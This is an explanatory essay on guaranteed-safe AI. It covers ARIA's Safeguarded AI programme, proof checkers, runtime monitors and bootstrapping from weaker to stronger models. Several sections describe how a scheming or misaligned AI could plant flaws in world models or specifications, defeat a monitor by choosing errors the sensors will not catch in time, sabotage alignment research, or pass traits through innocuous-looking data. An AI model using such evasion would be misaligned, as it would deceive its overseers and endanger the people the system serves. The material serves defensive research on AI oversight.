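The two sides disagreed most sharply about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that DNA synthesis machines should come with proofs that they cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

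In reply, Ammann suggested proving something easier. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is not infectious. Because the test over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

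This makes the problem much smaller, though the biology is still demanding. It also changes what the proof covers. A model of how viruses enter cells would miss a danger Dickson had mentioned, that a sequence can do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools. Omohundro offered a simpler solution, in which a biosafety board lists the sequences it considers safe and the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing else. No AI has to model the human body, but everyone has to trust the board, and nobody can make a new sequence until the board approves it.

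Dickson also pointed to the amount of data a model would need about the present state of the world. Mapping a millionth of one human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replied that complete data matters much less for bounds than for exact predictions. Dickson then asked how anyone would know that a machine matches the one the proof describes and has no hidden back doors or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods to tie a certificate to a particular system, and accepted that people would also have to be able to trust the hardware, which makes it part of the trusted base.

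### Doubts about scale and usefulness

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that the numbers inside a neural network are "completely intractable to reason about", even in a small model with only a few billion. Ammann largely agreed, and said that the guarantees were not meant to be about large AI models. That is right for the AI that drafts documents or searches for proofs, since nobody has to prove anything about it. The problem remains for the controller, because Dalrymple intended to verify neural networks in that role and planned to compress or retrain them until verification was possible.

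After Ammann's defence appeared, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but the dangers of powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann had already set out limits in the defence. She meant the approach for AIs too capable to deal with directly, but not so capable that they could discover new physics by thought alone. She considered it suitable for problems with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but a poor fit for chatbots or anything that depends on what particular individuals will do. She hoped that many narrow applications would add up to wide coverage.

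These limits remove the alleged inconsistency, because a powerful AI can do a narrow job. But they are a large concession, since most people use AI through open-ended conversation, which Ammann's proposal leaves to other methods.

Readers of a 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan had raised more practical doubts. One, who had simulated quantum chemistry for years, objected to the idea that the model "only" had to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it, because simulating a cube of material one nanometre across could take days on hundreds of processor cores. In her later defence, Ammann addresses this problem by proposing to model only the level of detail that matters. She cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in simulation. Its makers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But Ammann notes that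 the springs had no proven limit on their error. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be shown to be sound.

Another reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw in every computer the AI might touch. Someone replied that a cautious model could reject any action it could not rule out as an attack. The reader found this more plausible, but still didn't expect such a guarantee soon for an AI that does useful work. A third reader thought a provably safe robot factory was implausible and wanted small prototypes first. One of the explanation's authors later reviewed it and named the lack of prototypes as the biggest concern. ARIA has since invited proposals for prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

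The explanation raised a separate worry about the cap in Dalrymple's diagram, which would hold the drafters to human level. It said that an AI able to write the world model would already be more capable than one able to publish at a leading machine-learning conference, and that AI can start improving itself at that point. If so, the cap would not make the drafters safe. Ammann saw the required skills as an extension of what programming assistants could already do, and did not think they implied a sudden take-off. Progress since then has been gradual, which supports her on this point but doesn't show how far the assistants can be trusted.

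### Why people should stay in charge of the model

Dickson expected substantial AI help with modelling to arrive with superintelligence, if at all. Ammann expected it much sooner, and her defence here comes closest to the circularity objection. "Of course, we don't want to fully automate world modelling," she wrote, because that would let mistakes and the results of misalignment, such as scheming, into the model. She wanted narrow AI systems, fluent in the modelling language, to help human experts write in it. These systems might suggest a missing component, or show a surprising consequence of the current specification that helps a person notice a gap. Ideally, people could still audit the whole result.

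Ammann thus accepts premise 3, that a misaligned author could slip errors past people, at least when it is unsupervised. She replies that the author should not have the final say. Her reply depends on the AI being narrow and on people actually auditing the model, and events soon called both into question.

### The change of course

The 2024 plan included a single secure institution in Britain that would adapt frontier models to the programme's needs. Close to the application deadline, ARIA cancelled the competition to run the institution. By then Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be chosen. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), he said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. The specialised research seemed much less valuable because he now thought many of the abilities it was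 meant to develop would arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18m it had set aside for this work to the programme's tools.

ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as power grids. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the aim had been to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general chat service. This aim assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.

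In May 2026, Ammann set out the new plan in a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She thought a timely international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand AI-related dangers, starting with cyberattacks.

| | 2024 plan | Plan from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts models and specifications | AIs fine-tuned for the job, at roughly human level, with human experts | General frontier agents, with human experts |
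| What people review | Every patch | Chiefly specifications and assumptions, with tools that direct their attention |
| Who searches for proofs | Possibly superhuman AI | Many AI agents working in parallel |
| What accepts a proof | A verified proof checker | A small, trusted proof checker |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials | Cybersecurity |

The division of labour around the proof has hardly changed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI." To show how much speed is at stake, the call notes that people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system. In a 2025 benchmark, off-the-shelf language models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write only the programs and proofs. They produced programs with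 valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, but for only 27% in another.

Ammann is more cautious about the workflow as a whole. She writes that as proving gets easier, the trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her plan assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, but she lists how much they can help as an open question because it "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme will keep monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

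ARIA's slogan and Ammann's caveat are compatible, because the slogan is about proofs and the caveat also covers the documents the proofs rely on. But by adding the caveat, Ammann concedes a large part of the circularity objection.

### What general agents do to the original reply

The switch from Ammann's narrow assistants to general agents is a smaller change in kind than it seems, because the drafters in the 2024 plan were also adapted frontier models and would have known about many things besides river chemistry. But the programme has lost control over how capable the drafters are, since they will be as capable as whatever the AI companies release. The new thesis doesn't cap them at human level, and Ammann notes that AI systems already write code at superhuman levels in narrow settings.

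Human review has also become harder. Ammann hopes that a small team will be able to audit and trust the work of a much larger fleet of agents. If the fleet produces ten times as many patches and the team stays the same size, each patch gets a tenth of the attention. Better tools may make up for this by directing reviewers to the decisions that matter, but the reviewers then depend on the tools to pick the right ones. If another frontier agent does the picking, some of the trust has moved from the reviewers to that agent.

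For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, Ammann says that the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency. That would be a loss here, because the water-treatment plant's model was consistent even without the missing reaction.

The move into cybersecurity, by contrast, helps because the model has to cover much less of the world. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that work by sending bits through wires, so the model mainly has to describe how chips carry out instructions. Chip makers have already written that down, though in hundreds of pages of prose that is ambiguous in places. An AI that turns this prose into mathematics is working from a human-written source, and engineers can test the result against actual chips, so premise 2 is largely false for this kind of work.

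In its call, ARIA warns that the specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real attacks, and that the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in use. ARIA therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack what the other teams build. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack, and one week to study the results. The attackers can watch the work throughout, and no organisation may serve on both sides. This is a sensible test of the specification because an attacker can succeed without finding a mistake in a proof. The test would be weaker if both sides relied on the same AI and that AI tended to miss certain flaws.

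By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If they succeed, they will make it harder for a hostile AI to break into important systems, without anyone having to align it first. Containing an untrusted AI requires software it cannot break out of, so Hatfield-Dodds was too dismissive in writing, in the earlier exchange, that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Still, ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from purely technical attacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve such things as tricking employees, which no proof about code prevents.

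So the original reply has become stronger in the area where the programme now works, but weaker in the area it was designed for. Ammann still lists water and wastewater among possible later applications. If a town used the approach for these, the AI models drafting the documents might be cleverer than the town's chemists, the chemists would have more drafts to read, and the science would have gaps. The town could restore part of the 2024 plan by using an older, weaker model to draft the documents and a stronger one only to search for proofs.

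## Checks that work even if the author is dishonest: proof checkers and runtime monitors

The town could leave the proof search to the stronger model because engineers can check a proof without trusting its author. If they could check the world model and the specification the same way, premise 3 of the circularity objection would fail, because a misaligned author could no longer get errors past review. Engineers can check proofs this way almost completely, world models partly, and specifications hardly at all.

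### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. The computer could accept only programs with a digital signature from someone it trusts. But as Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code*, even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Necula's method relies on a proof instead:

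1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists which operations a program may perform, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. The supplier writes the program, notes for each loop a fact that stays true on every pass, and attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software goes through the program one instruction at a time and computes a formula. If someone can prove the formula, the program obeys the policy.
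4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves that formula. The recipient can then run the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The recipient computes the formula, so a supplier can't prove something easier and pass it off as the safety proof. The supplier writes the notes about loops, but a false note does no harm because the proof must also establish that every note is true. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it passes, the altered program is still safe.

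Necula's main example is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy lets the routine read only valid memory and requires it to return a whole number. The policy doesn't require the right total, so a routine that always returned zero would pass.

The recipient therefore has to trust the policy as well as the checker. Necula has the designer of the recipient's system, or another trusted person who knows it well, write the policy. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee apply the method to operating systems, where the recipient again sets the policy. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002), Appel, Michael and colleagues cut what must be trusted to the logic, the formal definition of safety and the checker, which together came to fewer than 2,700 lines of code, about a tenth as many as in other such systems.

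Necula's proof-carrying code answers the circularity objection wherever the recipient can write the policy. The gatekeeper in the Safeguarded AI programme has much the same structure, but AIs help to draft its policy, and proof-carrying code does not protect against a bad policy.

### Soundness against every author

Some claims have no short proof that a checker could read, but a checker can still test them by questioning whoever makes the claim, without knowing whether that party is honest. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Suppose a laboratory says it can tell apart the water from two wells, though the town's engineer cannot. The engineer tosses a coin in private to choose a well, sends the laboratory an unlabelled sample from it, and asks which well it came from. A laboratory that is bluffing has a one in two chance of being right each time, so its chance of getting through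 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this idea to AI. They train a model to answer a question and then convince a verifier, which here is a simple program written by people, that the answer is right. If F(x) is the right answer to question x, the verifier V has soundness error s when

Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s, for every prover P, every x and every y ≠ F(x).

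The prover P is whatever is trying to convince the verifier. "Every prover" includes those that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works, so the bound would hold against a misaligned superintelligence.

Soundness means that, for any question, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most s. A high average score on a benchmark gives no such guarantee for a particular answer. Soundness also sets a minimum for average accuracy. Wrong answers can add at most s to the verifier's acceptance rate, so if s is 1% and a model convinces the verifier 95% of the time, the model must be right at least 94% of the time.

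The bound applies to each attempt separately, which matters if a dishonest author can keep trying. With s = 0.001, an author that submits 1,000 wrong answers may have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If s is one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.1%. An ordinary proof checker doesn't rely on chance, so retrying doesn't help the author unless the checker has a bug.

All of this depends on the verifier. Amit and colleagues call it "the anchor of trust" and expect people to prove its soundness. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 paper, uses a language model as the verifier instead. In theory, if a false claim passes each round with probability at most q, it passes T rounds with probability at most q^T, which shrinks quickly when q is well below 1. But the paper reports that the verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. If a verifier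 lacks the knowledge to detect a particular flaw, q is close to 1 for that flaw, and more rounds help little.

The definition also requires a right answer that the verifier's designers can specify. They can do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The question of which reactions can occur in a river has a right answer too, but nobody knows how to write a program that would recognise it.

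### A proof about a question people had already asked

A result from October 2026 shows how well proof checking works when people have fixed the question in advance. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999 (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*).

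OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its AI had refuted ETH by finding an algorithm that counts all the solutions in less than exponential time. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. People or AIs write the formal proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks them.

Nobody had to trust the AI to accept the derivation, but somebody had to read the statement it proved. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) listed what reviewers needed to confirm, including that the Lean file described ordinary 3-SAT and defined a machine and running time as intended. The day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, in which he found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a weaker bound than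 the manuscript. In the Lean version, the running time is governed by 2 raised to a multiple of n(log log n)²/√(log n), whereas the manuscript has log log n without the square. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either version refutes ETH.

Szeider could compare the Lean file with definitions that researchers had used for decades before the AI wrote it. The plant's engineers have no equivalent for their world model. They would need a complete list of the river's reactions that was made before the AI drafted its own. If they had one, they would hardly need the AI's draft.

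A correct statement can guarantee less than readers expect. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the manuscript's bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. ETH is false, but this algorithm won't make anyone's software faster, because no computer could store an input that large. The theorem doesn't cover practical speed, just as the plant's certificate didn't cover whether the water was safe.

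### Checker bugs and misleading statements

A bug in a proof checker could make it accept an invalid proof. A valid proof can also mislead readers if its formal statement doesn't mean what they think it means. The Lean manual discusses both risks. It distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to trick the reader or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible default, because readers who take precautions against malice don't have to work out what the AI wanted.

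For everyday work among honest people, a tick in the editor is enough. More careful readers can list the axioms a proof relies on, to see whether someone has left a gap or assumed something extra. They can also run the stored proof through the kernel again. Against a seriously malicious author, the developers recommend a tool called comparator. As in Necula's scheme, the recipient decides what the author has to prove, in this case by writing the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the kernel accepts the proof and that the proof establishes that statement.

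Users can guard against bugs in the kernel by adding a second one. According to the documentation for comparator on Lean's package site, the result then depends on only one of the two being correct, which helps as long as they don't share the bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes another complete checker, written in Lean itself. It runs 20–50% slower than the official one but can check the whole of Lean's mathematical library. Because Lean can be used to reason about programs written in it, Carneiro could also prove parts of the kernel correct.

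These defences leave one risk that better software can't remove, which is human error in the trusted file. They also assume that the author of the proof didn't write that file. In an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said that an AI in training would find a trusted kernel much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true if the statement is fixed, but not if the AI also writes the statements, because it can then choose ones that are easy to prove.

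### Why a logic cannot prove its own soundness

Carneiro's proofs concern whether a program follows the rules of Lean's logic. Whether those rules could lead to a false conclusion is a separate question. Suppose a logic could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent logic can, because it proves everything, so such a proof would not be reassuring anyway.

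In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what this means for an AI that rewrites itself. Their agent acts only after proving that the action serves its goal. If it wants to build a successor that works the same way, it can't check every decision the successor will face, so it has to prove that any action the successor proves to be good is in fact good. If both use the same logic, the agent would have to use that logic to prove the logic itself sound. It could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but each later successor would need a weaker logic still, and eventually no further successor could be approved. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle.

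Gödel's limit resembles the circularity objection, but it is a different problem. People who accept a Lean proof don't need Lean's logic to certify itself, because they have other grounds for trusting it, including long experience with closely related systems. The proof's author doesn't choose the logic either, and the limit would still hold if every author were honest. Removing the limit also wouldn't fix the plant's world model, which is missing a reaction.

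### Monitoring the world model

A proof checker can't check whether a world model matches reality, but a runtime monitor can test the model's predictions against sensor readings while the plant is running. This test works the same way whatever the author's motives were.

Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. The monitor's task is also easier than the reviewers' task, because reviewers have to judge months in advance whether the model will be right, while the monitor only has to detect when it has gone wrong.

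When a runtime monitor detects a problem, the system needs a safe way to respond. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their sketch of a self-driving car, the backup has fewer rules to satisfy and uses its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

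In a design called black-box simplex, a monitor can switch control from an advanced controller, which can be an AI that nobody understands, to the backup, a simple baseline controller. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from there. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the advanced controller's next move could take the system out of the recoverable states. If so, the baseline controller takes over while the state is still recoverable.

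Suppose the treated water may contain at most 4.0 mg of disinfectant per litre. The baseline controller shuts off the dosing pump, but disinfectant already in the pipe can raise the level by another 0.5 mg, so a shutoff keeps the water within the limit only if the level is no higher than 3.5 mg. The level is now 3.1 mg, and the AI requests a dose that could add up to 0.3 mg. That would bring the level to 3.4 mg at most, so the monitor allows it. A minute later, with the level at 3.4 mg, the AI requests the same dose again. This could bring the level to 3.7 mg, so the monitor blocks the dose and the baseline controller shuts off the pump. The level peaks at no more than 3.9 mg. If the monitor had acted only when the level reached 4.0 mg, the level could have peaked at 4.5 mg.

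This argument would hold even if the AI wanted to poison the town, because it makes no assumption about the AI's goals. It relies on the figure of 0.5 mg, which some author has to supply, but engineers can test that figure by shutting off the pump a few times in different seasons and watching the gauge. They rely on a prediction of what happens in the minutes after the pump stops, rather than of everything the AI might do in a year.

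### What the plant's monitor would miss

That example was easy because the plant measures the disinfectant and someone has set a limit for it. The plant has no sensor or limit for the toxic by-product, so the simplex monitor would treat the water as recoverable no matter how much by-product it contained.

A monitor could still catch the reaction missing from the model indirectly, because the reaction uses up some of the disinfectant. Suppose the model predicts 3.0 mg per litre at the outlet, and the reaction lowers the actual level by 0.05 mg. If single readings are typically off by about 0.1 mg, one reading is not enough to detect the drop. The average of n readings is typically off by only 0.1/√n, which for 64 readings is 0.0125 mg, a quarter of the drop. With one reading a minute, the monitor could detect the drop in about an hour. This assumes that the errors are independent; a sensor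 that slowly drifted upwards could hide the drop.

Whether an hour is soon enough depends on the plant. Operators can hold treated water back if it spends four hours in a storage tank, but if it reaches the taps in half an hour, people will already have drunk it. A laboratory could test for the by-product itself, but the result might take days.

Low readings raise no alarm if the model sets only upper bounds, so a dishonest author can easily defeat the monitor. The plant's specification sets only maximum levels, so the author can make the model allow any lower level without making the proof harder, and can present this as caution. The wider a sound over-approximation is, the harder it is for a monitor to find a reading that contradicts it. The town could narrow this gap by requiring a minimum level of disinfectant, which it needs anyway to kill germs. The proof would then fail unless the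 model ruled out very low levels, though a small drop could still go unnoticed.

Even a timely alarm can lead to the wrong response. If the baseline controller responds to low disinfectant by adding more, it may produce more of the by-product. The engineers may have missed this when they verified the baseline, because their model also leaves out the reaction that forms the by-product. A better backup would rely on the model as little as possible, for example by closing the outlet and supplying the town with stored water that a laboratory has already tested.

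People can also add checks that don't depend on the model's list of chemicals. Some waterworks keep mussels or fish in a side channel and raise the alarm if the animals react badly. This could reveal a poison nobody had thought of, but not one that harms people only after months of drinking it.

An honest author's errors will sometimes show up in the monitor's sensor readings early enough for the backup to help, but an author who wants to do harm and knows where the sensors are can choose an error that won't show up in time.

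### Why specifications have no such check

A specification can be wrong even if the model is perfect. A proof checker tests the proof against the rules of logic, and a monitor tests the model against readings. But a program that tested whether a definition of harm was right would need a correct definition to compare it with, and that definition could itself be used as the specification.

Software can check some weaker properties of a specification by looking for contradictions in it, looking for a controller that satisfies it, or testing whether one version is stricter than another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers. A person would still have to decide which answer was right. The plant's forty limits don't contradict one another and a controller can meet them all, so neither of the first two checks would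 reveal that the by-product is missing from the specification.

Harm is especially hard to define because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a more modest requirement, that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then not need to model the consequences of the advice, but it would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which they consider difficult when nobody can read the AI's inner workings.

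The nearest equivalent to a runtime monitor is evidence of harm that the specification did not rule out. If hospital admissions rise while every listed chemical stays within its limit, the town can discover that its list is too short, but only after people have fallen ill. Someone still has to judge what the new limit should be.

Specifications are much easier to check when something formal already exists to compare them with. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is translating software from the programming language C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. Most of the specification is that the new program must do the same as the old one, which is available for comparison. An AI could write both the translation and the proof without anyone having to trust it. But the new program would also reproduce many of the old one's mistakes. In a more ambitious example,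 an AI infers what the old software was meant to do and writes a bug-free replacement. The old code doesn't settle what its programmers intended, so the AI is again writing the specification.

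## Starting from weaker systems: does trust carry over to stronger ones?

No program can check a specification the way a kernel checks a proof, so people need some other reason to trust whoever writes it. One way to get that reason is bootstrapping, in which people use a system they trust for a limited job to help build or check a stronger one, and then repeat the step. They can start with a system that is weak enough to understand, or too limited to do much harm. Whether this answers the circularity objection depends on how much of their trust is still justified when they reach the last system.

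### Szegedy's loop

The most concrete proposal comes from Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher and one of the co-authors of the paper that named guaranteed safe AI. Most mathematics exists only as informal prose, which a proof checker cannot read. In 2020 Szegedy proposed training AI to translate this literature into formal language and prove what it had translated. Dalrymple and colleagues outline the plan as a route to an expert-level prover:

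1. A language model indexes the literature of mathematics and computer science, so that other models can look up results.
2. A translator picks out definitions and statements and writes them in formal language. It learns at first from a small stock of translations that people have verified, and from practice at translating back and forth.
3. A prover, which has already trained on existing formal theorems, tries to prove each statement. It may use the informal proof as a sketch.
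4. A proof checker accepts or rejects the attempt.
5. The prover trains on the proofs that passed. The translator trains on the statements that now have proofs, as long as each is useful for proving other results in the way the informal original was.

The loop then starts again with a better translator and a better prover.

The condition in step 5 matters because a wrong translation can be easier to prove than a right one. Suppose the translator turns "every whole number above 1 has a prime factor" into "every whole number above 1 has a factor". The prover succeeds at once, since every number is a factor of itself. But Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs the prime factor. The prover can't complete that proof with the weaker statement, and this failure exposes the bad translation. The proof checker alone would not have found the mistake, because the proof of the weaker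 statement was valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers could train a system like this without raising serious safety concerns. They imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add proven facts to a library. It would not act on the outside world, and it would never learn to communicate with people about anything but mathematics. Training it only on mathematics and computer science would leave it knowing little about the rest of the world, which would limit its ability to seek power.

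This argument works well for an agent that developers train from scratch on mathematics. It is weaker for the loop, in which both the translator and the prover are large language models. A model trained on much of the web has learned a great deal about people before it is given any theorems to prove. Developers could train new language models on mathematics alone, but these would probably be worse at understanding prose, which is half of the translator's job. The computer science literature also includes plenty about hacking and how developers train AI.

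### What the loop leaves out

The translator, which writes the statements, matters more than the prover, because the checker catches the prover's mistakes. The town would like a similar translator to turn "the water is safe to drink" into a specification. But the translator gets no practice at this in the loop, and learns nothing there about river chemistry, human biology or what people count as harm.

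The loop also cannot catch a bad translation of that sentence, such as the plant's list of forty limits. In mathematics, a later theorem would fail and reveal the mistake, but no later theorems depend on the right definition of safe water.

The prover is safe largely because it knows so little about the world, but that also means it can't write a world model. An AI that knows enough chemistry and biology to write one may also know enough to plant a flaw in it. An AI too weak to plant a flaw that the town's chemists would miss may be too weak to find the reaction they missed. Dalrymple's human-level limit on the drafting AIs in ARIA's programme was an attempt to find a workable level of ability between these extremes.

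### Narrow skills, small tasks and easier judgements

One response is to divide the knowledge among several narrow systems. An AI trained on chemistry could propose reactions without any information about the plant's sensors, and another trained on toxicology could identify the poisonous products. Neither would have enough information to design a flaw that would harm the town. This helps against sabotage but can introduce accidental errors. The chemistry AI might leave out a by-product because only a trace of it forms, and the toxicology AI would then be unable to warn that a trace is enough to harm people.

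Decomposition, which breaks one hard judgement into many easy ones, would let people use a weaker AI. Suppose the river and the plant contain 100 compounds between them. An AI that couldn't write the whole world model might still be able to predict whether two given compounds react in warm water. Covering every pair would take 4,950 questions, which is not many for an AI, and the town could test a random sample of the answers in a laboratory. If the compound from the farm run-off is among the 100, one of those questions is about the reaction that made people ill.

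If that compound isn't on the list, the engineers won't find the reaction no matter how many questions they ask about pairs. Searching for missing compounds is easier than searching for missing reactions, but they still have to know that a list is complete. They would also need another 161,700 questions to cover every group of three compounds, and each reaction may produce a new compound that also reacts.

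Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems with decomposition. Some of the smaller tasks still need judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is hard when one mistaken assumption may have affected several of them. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into small pieces and the workers could listen to AIs debate it.

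A weaker AI might also review a stronger one's draft, since judging is often easier than writing. But current models have shown some weakness as judges. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

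### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. They used a small model to stand in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI cleverer than they are. The small model labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct labels.

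They measured the result as the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the larger model gets 80% after training on correct labels. If the larger model gets 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 75%, of the gap. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model released four years before GPT-4. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

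A student can do better than its teacher's mistakes would suggest, probably because it already has the relevant knowledge and uses the labels mainly to learn what task to do. This supports the bootstrapping reply for honest errors. But the researchers could measure the gap only because they had the correct labels, and the town has no correct world model to compare with its draft.

Carlsmith suggests that experiments of this kind could still help. If people can check problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success there is some evidence about level 3. He notes that this doesn't work on a scheming AI, because it could do well on everything people can check and then cheat on the rest.

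Researchers have since begun to automate this line of work. Bowkis and colleagues report that AI agents now try to improve scores on measures such as the performance gap recovered. They expect agents to eventually propose their own measures. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all later research that relied on that measure.

### Carlsmith's order of work

Carlsmith's essay is the most careful defence of bootstrapping, and it addresses the circularity objection directly. He proposes first building an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, because this is an easier problem and solving it would help with the rest. The plan would be in trouble if building this first AI required a lot of AI help with questions that no experiment can settle, since "on pain of circularity" that help would have to come from something other than the AI being built. He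 is cautiously optimistic that people won't need such help.

Carlsmith bases this on how well people can judge different kinds of research. They do best when progress means improving a single number. They also do fairly well in ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. They do much worse at what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think and argue. He would automate the experimental parts of alignment research first, then use the automated labour to find better ways of judging the conceptual parts. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot them.

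In Carlsmith's terms, the water plant's world model is mostly ordinary science. The town's chemists could delete twenty known reactions from it and count how many an AI reviewer puts back. A good score would be evidence that the reviewer can find omissions, but only ones that somebody already knew of. Defining harm is much more conceptual, and so is the final judgement that the model leaves out nothing important. Bootstrapping is therefore more promising for world models than for specifications.

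A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worried that AI might be better suited to making AI more capable than to making it safe. Companies can judge capabilities work by objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas people have to judge alignment research by their own fallible opinions and may not get a second chance after a serious failure. If the commenter is right, stronger systems may arrive before anyone has a trustworthy AI to help check them.

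For much of the essay, Carlsmith assumes that the AIs are not scheming. If they could be, reviewers need higher standards, because an AI might sabotage its research or deliberately withhold good ideas. He sees three possibilities: scheming doesn't arise in the AIs people want to use, people detect or prevent it, or they get good research out of AIs that are scheming. He calls the last "quite scary". The other two require evidence about the first system's motives that doesn't come from a later system in the chain. Experiments on current models give some idea of how hard this evidence is to get.

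### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A weaker system can help build a stronger one by writing some of its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up traits from such data even when the data seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that isn't made up solely of correctly formatted numbers, then train another model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers cats.

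Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that developers adapted both from the same trained network. They explained that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output also makes it more like the other in unrelated ways. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a test with a million lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student built on Llama, a different family of models, named cats in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

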